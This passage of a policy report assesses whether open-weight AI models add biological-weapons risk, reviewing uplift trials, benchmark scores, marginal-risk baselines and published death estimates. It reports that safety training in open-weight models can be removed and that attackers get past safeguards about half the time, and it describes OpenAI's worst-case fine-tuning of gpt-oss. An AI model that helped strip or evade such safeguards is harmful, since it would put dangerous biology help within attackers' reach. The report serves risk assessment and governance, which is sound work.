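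Newer models will therefore help novices much more if bad advice was the main thing holding them back in 2025, but not if it was mainly their lack of hands-on practice. Rodriguez and colleagues think bad advice was a large part of the problem, and they report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found.

Some of their colleagues at SecureBio go further and argue that people overrate practical skill as a barrier. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) say that a beginner can learn basic techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. They say expert judgement takes years, but think a dangerous outcome may not require it. Hymans similarly complains that studies of weapons programmes judge success by what an army would want.

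The evidence on this is mixed. More than half of the people who had only the internet learned to keep cells alive, which experts had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, but very few produced the harmless virus. Jia and colleagues also point to the thousands of students who compete each year to engineer living things, but those students mostly have teachers and a proper laboratory. The virologists at the Soviet institute Vector started with far more than basic skills and still needed years to learn weapons work. Jia and colleagues are probably right that inexperience alone will not stop a determined person from learning routine laboratory work, but that does not come close to showing that the same person could build a weapon.

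### What the Virology Capabilities Test measures

The most quoted result about AI and biological weapons comes from the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, the leading model scored 43.8 per cent, while virologists answering questions in their own areas of expertise scored 22.1 per cent.

Virologists wrote the VCT's questions about laboratory methods and experiments that have gone wrong, so the test is harder and more practical than a textbook exam. A good score is evidence that a model has some of the troubleshooting knowledge that laboratories usually pass on by word of mouth. Zhang and colleagues also showed that novices can get some of this knowledge from models, since they scored 28 per cent on the VCT with models and 5 per cent without.

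A model with a high VCT score may still be unable to take a beginner through a dangerous project. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that the test's questions leave out explicitly hazardous material. The questions were also written by experts, who had already noticed the problem, decided which details matter and described them in the right terms. A beginner with a dish of dying cells would have to do all of that before the model could help, and would then have to carry out the advice.

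The full test has 279 questions, but Beam's developers left out the 172 that need an image. A score on the other 107 is not comparable with a score on the whole test.

### What the trials leave out

Every trial simplifies the job that a real attacker would face.

| Trial | AI models | Time | What the participants did not have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Mainly closed models from the first half of 2025 | Up to 13 hours for a task | Any physical work |
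| Gupta and colleagues | One unnamed model before its release | One or two planning sessions | Carry out the plan |
| Hong and colleagues | The best closed models of mid-2025 | 39 sessions of four hours | Set up a laboratory, obtain materials, combine the tasks into one project, hide |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | OpenAI's o1 | About three days for an attempt | Set up a laboratory, obtain materials, hide |

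These omissions mostly make the trials easier than real life. Participants in the Active Site trial had a fully equipped laboratory, hourly pay and nothing to hide. Secrecy seriously damaged the weapons programmes of states and of Aum Shinrikyo, and researchers have no good way to imitate it in a trial. The harmless stand-in tasks also stop well short of producing anything an attacker could use.

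In other ways the participants had it harder. They could work only four hours a day, could not study at home or ask anyone for advice, and had four hours of training in how to use AI. Somebody determined to kill people might spend years on the project and get much better at using the models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

AI is also hard to test in randomized trials. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run uplift trials in biology and other fields. AI companies keep changing their models, whereas a drug stays the same during a trial. In the Active Site trial, the group using AI gained access to two new models partway through. Participants also get better at using AI from year to year, so the results of a 2025 trial of novices may not hold for novices in 2027.

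The comparison group is another problem. Search engines now put AI answers at the top of the page, so researchers have to block them to create an "internet only" group. As more people use AI, that group becomes less representative of real users. It is also the wrong baseline for a company deciding whether to publish a model's weights, because people already have other models.

The public evidence is also incomplete. Of the 16 trials that Paskov and colleagues discussed in their interviews, three will probably never be published, for reasons of security or commercial secrecy. Both people who worry about AI and sceptics can suspect that the missing results support their view.

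Finally, the trials are slow. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that the Active Site trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million. When the results came out in February 2026, the models the participants had used were more than half a year old. If open-weight models are three to eight months behind the best closed ones, the best open-weight models are now more capable in general than any the participants used.

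### The strongest models in late 2026

Much of the evidence on the newest models comes from tests of the models working alone and from companies' own assessments. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower of its capability thresholds for biological weapons. That threshold covers help with known weapons for people with basic technical training.

A company may treat a model as having reached a threshold because tests show that it has, or because the company can no longer rule it out. The second reason is becoming more common. In the work on threat actors, Zhang reports that Anthropic said in February 2026 that ruling out its next threshold might soon be "difficult or impossible". Zhang also quotes the AI researcher David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

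Anthropic has been more definite about a stronger model, Claude Fable 5. Its assessments show that the model could give a malicious actor "significant uplift", according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), which defines this as capabilities that the person could not find anywhere else. Because of this risk, Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions when it launched the model. But the announcement does not specify how skilled the actor would have to be, and it includes state programmes among the dangers. Fable 5 might help a beginner much less than it helps a trained virologist.

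Other tests suggest that beginners would still get bad advice. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests whether models can plan complete experiments that involve copying and joining DNA, which is routine work in biology. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 30.6 per cent overall. Of the 50 tasks that called for a full set of instructions, it succeeded on 36 at least once in ten tries. That would be very useful to an expert, who could pick out the good plan. A beginner would not know which plan to follow, because the bad ones usually looked complete and well reasoned, and only someone who already knew the work could see what was wrong with them. Some of the failures were only gaps in the write-up, so the score somewhat understates the model's knowledge of biology.

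The companies have also begun to test whether a model can do laboratory work without a skilled person. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an evaluation in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to carry out as much as it could of a simulated laboratory project on harmless organisms. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that, in real laboratories, a robot has already assembled DNA correctly by following instructions written by an older OpenAI model. If this kind of automation becomes cheap and common, a person's lack of practical skill will matter much less. For now, it mostly helps people with access to an automated laboratory, which few lone attackers have.

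A repeat of the Active Site trial with today's models would probably find a larger benefit, because the models now give better advice. Most novices would still fail, even if the benefit were large. If the models tripled the success rate of the internet-only group, about 20 per cent would finish the core tasks, and they would be working in a laboratory that somebody else had built and stocked.

People who already know some biology are a greater concern than complete beginners. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that those with basic university training may gain more from AI, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. Anthropic's lower threshold also describes this group. The Amazon exercise included people with some training and found no material benefit in biology, but it tested only written plans. Hong and colleagues excluded anyone with more than two weeks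 of hands-on experience in the main techniques, so their trial provides little evidence of what a biology graduate could do with the same models.

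## What does releasing the weights add to the risk?

Comparing people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet shows how useful the model is, but not how much risk its release would add. For a particular attacker, this marginal risk depends on how much better he would do with the new model than with the best help he could get if the company kept the weights private.

### One release, three baselines

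Suppose, with invented numbers, that a determined beginner has a 4 per cent chance of finishing a difficult project with only the internet. The chance is 10 per cent with the best open-weight model already available, and would be 16 per cent with the best closed model if it answered every question. A company now wants to publish the weights of a model that would give the beginner an 11 per cent chance.

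| What the beginner would otherwise use | Chance without the release | What the release adds |
|---|---|---|
| The internet only | 4% | 7 points |
| The best closed model, if its safeguards always hold | 4% | 7 points |
| The best closed model, if its safeguards fail for half of beginners | 10% on average | 3.5 points on average |
| The best closed model, if its safeguards never hold | 16% | Nothing |
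| The best open-weight model already available | 10% | 1 point |

(If the safeguards fail for half of beginners, those who get through stay with the closed model and gain nothing from the release. The others gain seven points.)

All of these sums are correct, but a real attacker can choose any model on the list. The release adds at most one percentage point, because everyone can already download a model that gives them a 10 per cent chance. Developers deciding on a single release are right to compare their model with the best one that people already have.

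The internet is the right baseline for the broader question of how much risk AI models have added altogether. That could be a lot. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus with AI as with the internet alone.

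The closed-model baseline is the hardest to estimate because it depends on how well the safeguards work. Nine in ten of the novices whom Zhang and colleagues tested gave no sign of trouble with the safeguards. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review by a large international group of experts, put sophisticated attackers' rate of getting past safeguards at about half when they had ten attempts. On those figures, an open-weight model only as good as the closed ones would have added fairly little risk. But some companies have since made their safeguards much stricter, as Anthropic did at the launch of Fable 5, so an equally good open-weight model would add more risk now.

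The baseline also depends on the attacker, since a government with its own virologists already has much of the knowledge a beginner could get from a chatbot.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published the weights of its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous somebody else could make the larger one. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how they trained one version to stop refusing requests and others to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking. OpenAI did not publish these versions.

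The researchers considered an attacker who had technical skill, specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but lacked the means to build such a model from scratch. That sounds more like a well-funded group or a modest state programme than a lone attacker.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions about biology that the company asked before releasing the weights. The first was whether an attacker could train the model to reach "High", the capability threshold at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the worst-case version did not reach it. The second was whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open-weight models. On most of the tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of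 gpt-oss.

Wallace and colleagues compared the worst-case gpt-oss with a closed model, OpenAI's own o3, which the company had judged to be below the High threshold. The worst-case gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. On outside tests from SecureBio, the two scored about the same, and gpt-oss was three to five points ahead of a leading DeepSeek model. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability.

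The study probably overstated gpt-oss's lead over rival open-weight models, because those models did not get the same worst-case training and their true abilities were probably higher than their scores. But the researchers had limited training data and used fairly simple tools, so they may not have found the worst that an attacker could do. The closed model in the comparison, o3, was useful for checking whether gpt-oss was below the High threshold, but it was not the most capable closed model for biology, because OpenAI was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in that area.

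The answer to OpenAI's first question has probably changed since then. By the summer of 2026, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 was about level overall with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released five months after ChatGPT Agent. Overall ability is not the same as ability in biology, but it would be surprising if every open-weight model were still below the threshold that OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as reaching in July 2025.

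In 2025 both of OpenAI's tests supported release. A developer who applied the same tests to a leading open-weight model today might find that it is above the threshold but adds little to what people can already download. The first result would count against release and the second would support it, so the developer would have to decide which matters more.

### Reflection AI's trial with twenty people

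When the American company Reflection AI released Beam in November 2026, it judged the model's biological risk mainly by comparison with other open-weight models. It rated the risk "Limited", which the *Beam Model Technical Report* defines as no material change relative to comparable open-weight models.

One of its results shows how much depends on that baseline. Beam scored 61 per cent on a test of laboratory knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, where 31 per cent is enough to beat the median expert. Its score looks alarming compared with experts' but unremarkable compared with other models', because all 13 open-weight models tested easily beat the median expert, and the top five, led by Beam, were within one percentage point of each other.

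Reflection also ran a small trial with 20 participants who had no background in science or technology and no education beyond undergraduate level. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3. The models were given false names so that nobody knew which one they were using. Each participant had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, using only the model and doing no laboratory work. An expert then marked the plans on 14 points.

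| | Beam | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 | 10 |
| Participants who scored zero | 9 | 8 |
| Median score | 0 | 0 |
| Mean score | 0.4 | 6.6 |

Almost all the difference between the means comes from one Kimi K3 user, who scored 56. Without that user, the Kimi K3 mean falls to about 1. Reflection concluded that neither model materially helps novices, though it said the trial was too small to be statistically significant and treated it as one piece of evidence among several.

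The trial provides very little evidence about which model is more dangerous. Seventeen of the 20 participants scored zero, so the task was too hard to separate the two groups. Beam also refuses dangerous biology requests much more often than Kimi K3 does. Some Beam users may have scored badly because of these refusals, which an attacker could remove.

The claim that neither model offers material help is more plausible, but the trial can't establish it either, because it had no internet-only group for comparison. The low scores do suggest that a typical novice can't get a good plan out of either model in an afternoon.

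If a thousand people wanted to build a biological weapon, though, the danger would come mainly from the few who did best, not from typical novices. One of the ten people with Kimi K3 scored 56, far higher than the rest. That person may have been lucky or unusually good at using AI. With only one such case in ten, the true share of novices who could do as well might be below 1 per cent or above 40 per cent. Similarly, if one Beam user in ten could write a good plan, a group of ten would still contain no such person about a third of the time. The score of 56 doesn't mean the plan would have worked, but it isn't reassuring, and it justifies a larger trial.

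### The ratchet objection

The most serious objection to judging releases by their marginal risk is that the total risk can build up unnoticed, because each release looks harmless next to the previous one and then becomes part of the baseline for the next. The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* calls this a "boiling frog" scenario.

Suppose a beginner has a 1 per cent chance of completing a dangerous project, and each new open-weight model raises that chance by a tenth. The first release takes it to 1.1 per cent. A trial would need more than 150,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, so the developer can honestly report that it found no increase. After ten releases the chance is 2.6 per cent, and after twenty it is 6.7 per cent, nearly seven times the original, although no developer has done anything that looked reckless.

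Small trials make the problem worse. Reflection's trial was too small to detect even a large difference between Beam and Kimi K3. If another company compares its own model with Beam in a trial of the same size, it will probably also find no significant difference, even if the models differ.

This objection applies especially to open-weight models because nobody can recall them after release. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" to make each open-weight release depend on a comparison with the last. Some developers accept the point. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of open-weight releases could reach a dangerous level without any clear jump. Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, and the AI safety organisation Concordia AI make the same point in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues,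 2026). The framework recommends that developers periodically check whether the cumulative trend has changed what is safe to release.

Judging a release by its marginal risk makes sense for a single decision. If a model is no better than one that everybody can download, withholding it protects nobody and deprives people of its benefits. But because of the ratchet, the same rule can produce a bad result when every company follows it.

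The obvious remedy is to add a fixed limit, such as OpenAI's High threshold, that doesn't move when another company publishes a better model. But this may achieve little if only one company keeps to the limit because, as *Beyond the Binary* points out, another can freely publish a model that the first would consider too dangerous to release. A fixed limit slows the release of increasingly dangerous models only if all the companies near the frontier keep to it, and several of them are Chinese.

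More capable models also don't necessarily cause proportionally more deaths. Tse and colleagues argue that the acceptable level of capability depends on how well society can cope, for example through checks on DNA orders. If defences improve faster than open-weight models do, the total risk could fall even as each release adds some risk. But a developer comparing its model with last month's would not notice whether the total risk was rising or falling.

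### How open-weight and closed models behave in tests

Published government tests of open-weight models in 2026 cover hacking better than biology. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts recent open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, also jointly tested Kimi K3, but CAISI's account of that test is about hacking, so it doesn't help assess the biological risk.

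CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions much more often, and in more detail, than the American models it tested, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI measured whether the models answered and how much detail they gave, but not whether the answers were right.

The test can't separate the effect of a model's country of origin from the effect of open weights, because the Chinese models were open-weight and the American ones were closed.

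Reflection's tests help a little here, since they covered only open-weight models. The three most cautious models, including Beam and gpt-oss, refused 61 to 77 per cent of high-risk biology requests, so an open-weight model can be fairly cautious when it is released. The other ten refused 36 per cent or less. They included every model tested from Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba, but also one from the American chipmaker Nvidia, so American models aren't always cautious either.

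Testers outside the West are also concerned about biology. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Lab (2025) could not rule out that most of the models it had evaluated were in its "yellow zone" for biological and chemical risks, where a developer should take extra precautions. It said it would need more detailed work before making any stronger claim.

The organisation Tech Against Terrorism (2026) compared open-weight and closed models more directly. In July it launched a benchmark at the United Nations with a pilot test of 23 open-weight models and four closed ones. The test covered many kinds of help that a terrorist might want, most of them unrelated to biology. Around a third of the nearly 2,500 answers gave real assistance beyond what an ordinary search would find. The testers asked one question at a time and didn't try again after a refusal, so persistent users would probably have got more.

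Whether a model was open-weight or closed did not determine how safe it was. Claude, a closed model from Anthropic, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, came out safest, and MiniMax, from China, was close behind. Four closed models are too few for a precise comparison, but the result fits Reflection's finding that open-weight models differ greatly from one another.

The big difference appeared in two open-weight models that somebody had already modified to remove their safety training. One complied with 89 per cent of the harmful requests and the other with all of them. A test of the original model therefore measures only how it behaves for users who don't modify it. A determined attacker can get about as much help from a cautious open-weight model as from a permissive one of equal ability. A cautious model may still stop somebody curious or impulsive who wouldn't look for a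 modified copy.

Tech Against Terrorism describes the problem with open-weight models as one of control. It wants more checks on how companies evaluate and distribute them, but does not want a ban.

### What is lost when nobody can see the users

A company that can watch its users may notice an account asking worrying questions for weeks, alert the police, or search its records after an attack. Tse and colleagues explain that once the weights are public, the company can no longer trace misuse to its source. It also loses evidence that would help it decide whether to publish the next model.

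Licence terms are a poor substitute. *Beyond the Binary* cites allegations that Meta's open-weight models served Chinese military purposes, which their licence explicitly prohibited.

Monitoring should work best against the people who need the most help. Suppose that each dangerous conversation has a 1 per cent chance of being noticed. A beginner who needs 200 conversations then has an 87 per cent chance of being noticed at least once, while an expert who needs ten has about a 10 per cent chance. The real chances would not be independent, since somebody who is careful once is likely to be careful again, but a beginner will still usually have more conversations that could be noticed. On this reasoning, the loss of monitoring helps lone attackers with little training more than anyone else.

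However, those people would also find it hardest to run the best models in private. Tse and colleagues argue that the largest open-weight models take so much computing power and expertise to run and modify that the risk is concentrated among well-resourced actors. A skilled team could remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for everyone, but a lone attacker would still need somewhere to run it. He could use a smaller, weaker model or pay a company that hosts large ones. The company can monitor its users, but if it doesn't, the attacker gets much the same privacy as someone with his own machines.

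A major power gains little from being able to run an open-weight model privately, because it can hire experts and may be able to train a good model of its own. Governments that can afford a rack of chips but can't build a leading model gain the most. If they used a closed model, they would have to show a foreign company, and perhaps a foreign intelligence service, what their scientists were working on. A rich non-state group like Aum Shinrikyo would be in a similar position.

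For the largest models, the loss of monitoring probably adds most to the risk from modest state programmes and well-funded groups. That could change as smaller models improve. Wallace and colleagues thought even small open-weight models might reach the High threshold if progress continued at a similar pace. Once a model that reaches it runs on an ordinary desktop computer, a lone attacker could ask it for help every day for a year without anyone else knowing.

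## How likely is it that a terrorist or lone attacker would succeed with AI help?

An attacker with a private copy of a capable model would still have to succeed in the laboratory, avoid arrest and release a virus that spreads. Very few people would want to try. Published estimates put the yearly chance of an epidemic started this way at a few tenths of a per cent or less today, rising to about 1 per cent if AI gave much more practical help than the trials have found so far. These estimates all depend heavily on a guess about how many people would try.

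### Righetti's model of a lone attack

The most detailed estimate is Righetti's. It covers only lone attackers who try to start an epidemic, and it multiplies six numbers:

1. how many people of a given type could afford to try
2. the share of them who could make a known virus in a working laboratory
3. the share of those who would get past the other obstacles, such as the police
4. the share who would try in a given year
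5. the chance that a released virus causes an epidemic
6. the number of people the epidemic would kill

Righetti does this once for conditions in early 2025 and once for a future in which AI has passed two tests. In the first, a randomized trial shows that AI enables an extra 10 per cent of science graduates to recreate a virus as complex as influenza within three months. In the second, a panel of security experts rates attack plans written with AI help as "satisfactory". The future scenario assumes no new precautions, so it roughly describes what would happen if an open-weight model had these abilities.

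| | Biology PhDs | Other science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who could afford to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share able to make a known virus, early 2025 | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| The same share with AI help | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Share of those who would get past the other obstacles | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| People per million who would try each year, early 2025 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
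| The same rate with AI help | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

(Righetti's summary table labels the fourth row as the share whom somebody would catch or stop, but the figures are the share who would get through. A more detailed table has 26 per cent instead of 33.)

The last two numbers are the same for all three groups. Righetti gives a released virus a 20 per cent chance of causing an epidemic, because the attacker may choose a virus that doesn't spread well or health authorities may contain it. Righetti's figure for deaths in an epidemic is 2.5 million.

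The head-counts are the most reliable part of the estimate. Righetti scaled US degree statistics up to the whole world and excluded people who couldn't afford the equipment.

The share of people able to make a virus is much less certain, and it depends partly on how long they keep trying. Righetti uses terrorist case studies and a survey to estimate that only about a third of those who put in one month of effort would put in three, and only 8 per cent would put in a year. A model would therefore make a big difference only if it helped people who would otherwise give up after three to six months.

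For the other obstacles, Righetti looked at how often terrorists and criminals fail. In one database, 10 of the 48 individuals who had sought a biological weapon got one. In one study of lone attackers, about three quarters gave some hint of their plans beforehand. Righetti then assumed a higher success rate, because someone who could make a virus would probably be better than most at the other steps.

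This share stays the same in the AI scenario. Righetti assumes that AI would help with planning but also bring less able people to this stage, and that the two effects would roughly cancel out. This assumption may be too optimistic. GovAI's *AI and Bomb Plots* points out that AI could also make plotters harder to detect, for instance if they no longer needed to contact others for support.

The results below give 90 per cent ranges in brackets. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) reviewed the model and gave their own figures.

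| | Early 2025 | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| People able to carry out an attack | 89,000 (23,000–405,000) | 981,000 (206,000–4.9 million) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| Reviewers' median for the yearly chance | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Reviewers' median for expected deaths | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

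AI help adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year by Righetti's estimate and about 6,000 by the reviewers'. The subject experts alone estimated a smaller increase, from 5,000 to 7,000. One of them was Kathleen Vogel, who has criticized threat assessments for concentrating on technology, but the individual answers are anonymous.

The agreement between Righetti and the reviewers is less reassuring because the reviewers had read a draft containing Righetti's figures, which probably pulled their own estimates closer. Even so, on several of the six numbers, some reviewers gave ranges that did not overlap.

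AI help also changes which attackers account for most of the risk. People with biology PhDs make up less than 0.1 per cent of the people in the table, but by the table's figures they account for about 70 per cent of the risk in early 2025. With AI help, they account for less than 20 per cent, and other science graduates account for more than 60 per cent.

Nearly half of the increase in risk comes from the last row of the table, where Righetti assumes that twice as many people without a biology PhD would try once AI had improved their chances. The assumption is plausible, but no trial of an AI model can test it.

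Righetti also considers a more extreme case, in which AI helps people find a virus more dangerous than those already known. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only a little further, to 1.3 per cent, but expected deaths go up to 52,000 because each epidemic kills four times as many people.

### Why the figures in the table do not multiply out

Multiplying the table's AI figures together gives a yearly chance of about 1.4 per cent rather than 1.05, and about 34,000 expected deaths rather than 14,000.

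This is because Righetti gave each of the six numbers a range. A computer picked a value from each range, multiplied the six values together, and repeated this 100,000 times. The published results are medians, so half of the runs came out higher and half lower. The ranges are lopsided, with a few values far above the rest, and those few values raise an average much more than a median. Some of the figures in the table are closer to averages. The clearest case is the figure of 2.5 million deaths, for which the median is only about 1 million, given the range of 100,000 to 10 million and the shape Righetti assumed for it.

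Righetti's 2,000 and 14,000 are medians, although the report calls them expected deaths. The expected number of deaths is the average, which can be much higher than the median. If three equally credible experts say that a danger will kill 100, 1,000 and 40,000 people a year, the median is 1,000 but the average is 13,700. Judging by the published ranges, Righetti's averages are about four times the medians, at roughly 8,000 and 58,000, so AI help would add about 50,000 expected deaths a year. These averages depend on a small number of very bad runs, so they are even less certain than the medians, but they are the right figures to compare with other estimates of expected deaths.

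### Greenblatt's estimate for open-weight models

In *When is it important that open weight models aren't released* (2025), AI safety researcher Greenblatt expects about 100,000 additional deaths a year if developers release the weights of models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. This estimate is relative to a world where nobody releases such models and the closed ones have good safeguards, the baseline against which a release adds the most risk.

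Greenblatt assumes that Covid-19 killed about 30 million people and that open-weight models would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". An increase of 0.1 percentage points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 would require an increase of about 0.33 points, or one extra pandemic every 300 years. Some of the difference may come from the possibility of a pandemic much worse than Covid-19, since Greenblatt stresses that a few extreme outcomes account for much of the expected harm.

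Greenblatt's increase in probability is smaller than Righetti's, which is 0.9 percentage points. Greenblatt's estimate of total deaths is higher because it assumes each pandemic kills twelve times as many people. With Righetti's figure of 2.5 million deaths, Greenblatt's calculation gives about 8,000 deaths a year. The two estimates describe different events, because Righetti counts any epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths, and most of those would be far smaller than Covid-19. When we use averages for both, the estimates differ by only about a factor of two, which is very close for a subject like this.

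Greenblatt says the estimate depends a lot on how many "at-least-slightly-competent bioterrorists" there are. That number would be much higher if a few early attacks with heavy media coverage inspired imitators, as mass shootings have in the United States.

A reader objected that very few people seem to be trying to kill as many others as they can. The security writer Bruce Schneier once ran a contest for ideas about how terrorists could do great damage cheaply. People sent in plenty of ideas that needed no biology, and terrorists haven't carried them out. Greenblatt agreed that this lowers the risk substantially, but said that a handful of slightly competent attempts would be enough to justify such a low probability.

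That answer is reasonable up to a point. A third of a percentage point is small, and it would be hard to show that it is too high, but it would be just as hard to rule out 0.03 points, which would cut the estimate to 10,000 deaths a year.

The estimate dates from June 2025 and covers the risk from the arrival of such open-weight models as a whole, not the risk added by one more.

### What forecasters expect

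*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3 per cent, and 1.5 per cent if AI models had gained several new abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

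The participants also made forecasts for different safeguards. Righetti, who used the survey as evidence for several of the six numbers, reports that synthesis screening mattered especially. In synthesis screening, DNA suppliers check what customers order and who they are. If screening were better and compulsory, far fewer people might get past the obstacles outside the laboratory.

Since then, AI models have overtaken individual virologists on written tests of troubleshooting, sooner than most forecasters expected. But the Active Site trial found that the models of mid-2025 gave novices little measurable help in a real laboratory, so the test results are not enough to conclude that the 1.5 per cent scenario has arrived.

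Before the results of that trial came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports how accurate the predictions were.

| Share of novices finishing the core tasks | Internet only | With AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
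| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were the furthest off, although they know the work best. One trial and 17 people are a small sample, but the result is a reason to be careful with expert opinion about what novices can do, including the opinions behind Righetti's estimate that 1 per cent of science graduates could already make a virus.

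The median forecast probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage was 0.3 per cent before the trial and 0.2 per cent afterwards. Of the 65 people who answered both surveys, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 did not change it and 9 raised it.

Parry and colleagues also asked people what they would forecast if a later trial found that AI helped novices more. If 25 per cent of novices with AI finished the tasks, compared with 5 per cent of those without it, the median forecast for an outbreak would be 0.7 per cent. If half of the novices with AI finished, it would be 1.3 per cent. A fivefold improvement in the laboratory therefore roughly doubles the forecast risk. The risk presumably rises less than fivefold because "human-caused" outbreaks include laboratory accidents, which don't involve novices, and because a novice who succeeds in the laboratory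 still faces the other obstacles.

Most of the forecasters don't expect such a result soon. Their median prediction is that 7 per cent of novices with AI would finish a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11 per cent in 2030. Those figures look low, because the models of 2026 give better advice than those the novices used, and the forecasters may have overcorrected after one surprising result.

None of these estimates is fully independent of the others. Righetti relied partly on the institute's 2025 survey, and the five superforecasters who reviewed Righetti's model had taken part in that survey. The agreement among the estimates shows that a fairly small group of informed people think alike, which is weaker evidence than agreement among several separate studies would be.

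### How many people would try

The fourth number in Righetti's model, the share of people who would try, has the weakest evidence behind it. Righetti approached it in four ways:

- Case studies of terrorists who sought unconventional weapons turned up about two science graduates in thirty years who might have chosen a contagious agent if they could. Righetti converts this to 0.01 attempts per million people per year.
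- A comparison with attempts to assassinate US presidents gave 0.1 per million. Spread over the whole US population, the 32 known plots since the Second World War come to only about 0.002, so this is better read as a judgement than as a count.
- An estimate of how many people hold beliefs that might justify mass killing, and how many act on such beliefs, gave between 0.00002 and 0.01 per million.
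- The survey of experts and forecasters gave anything from 0.01 to 100 per million for science graduates. Righetti thinks some of them misread the question.

The highest of these figures is five million times the lowest. Righetti chose 0.03 per million for science graduates, or one person worldwide every year or two. That is several times the rate in the case studies because he assumed, reasonably, that the public doesn't hear about every plot. For ricin, there has been about one known case every three years in the United States, but some of the experts Righetti spoke to thought that more than ten people a year intended to use it.

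The result is very sensitive to this number. When Righetti raised only the share of science graduates who could make a virus, to 10 per cent, expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year. Raising only the share who try, to one in a million, kept them below 33,000. Raising both pushed them above Greenblatt's figure of 100,000. One in a million science graduates is twenty people a year, so much of the disagreement about lone attackers is about whether roughly one graduate a year would try or twenty.

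### What terrorists want from a weapon

The behaviour of organised terrorist groups suggests that the likelihood of success is towards the low end. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026) argues that terrorists usually choose cheap, dependable weapons because a failed attack can expose the whole group. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80 per cent of terrorist attacks in the past decade. CTC Sentinel's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* (2026) likewise says that terrorists favour accessible, reliable technology. A contagious virus is neither accessible nor reliable, and nobody can test one thoroughly without risking an outbreak.

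Most groups also have people they want to protect. Byman and Subrahmanian note that even Islamic State would not want to infect large numbers of its own supporters. Righetti adds that Covid-19, which showed how much harm a virus can do, does not seem to have made al-Qaeda or Islamic State more interested in biological weapons.

These arguments apply much less to someone who acts alone and hates everybody. Byman and Subrahmanian think the greater danger comes from cults and from what the FBI calls "nihilistic violent extremists", who want society to collapse and have no supporters to lose. There is little evidence about how many of them would choose biological weapons, and al-Qaeda's past behaviour is a poor guide because al-Qaeda had political aims.

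Terrorism can also change quickly. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen during the 2010s, and people with no connection to any group carried out half of them. A yearly rate based on three quiet decades would not reflect a change like that.

*Open Questions On Open Weights*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, cites the incompetence of most bioterrorists as a reason to worry less. Among the attacks by non-state actors on Wikipedia's list, the median death toll is zero. This is good evidence about the typical attacker, but most of the danger comes from the few who are competent.

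### Whether militants use AI

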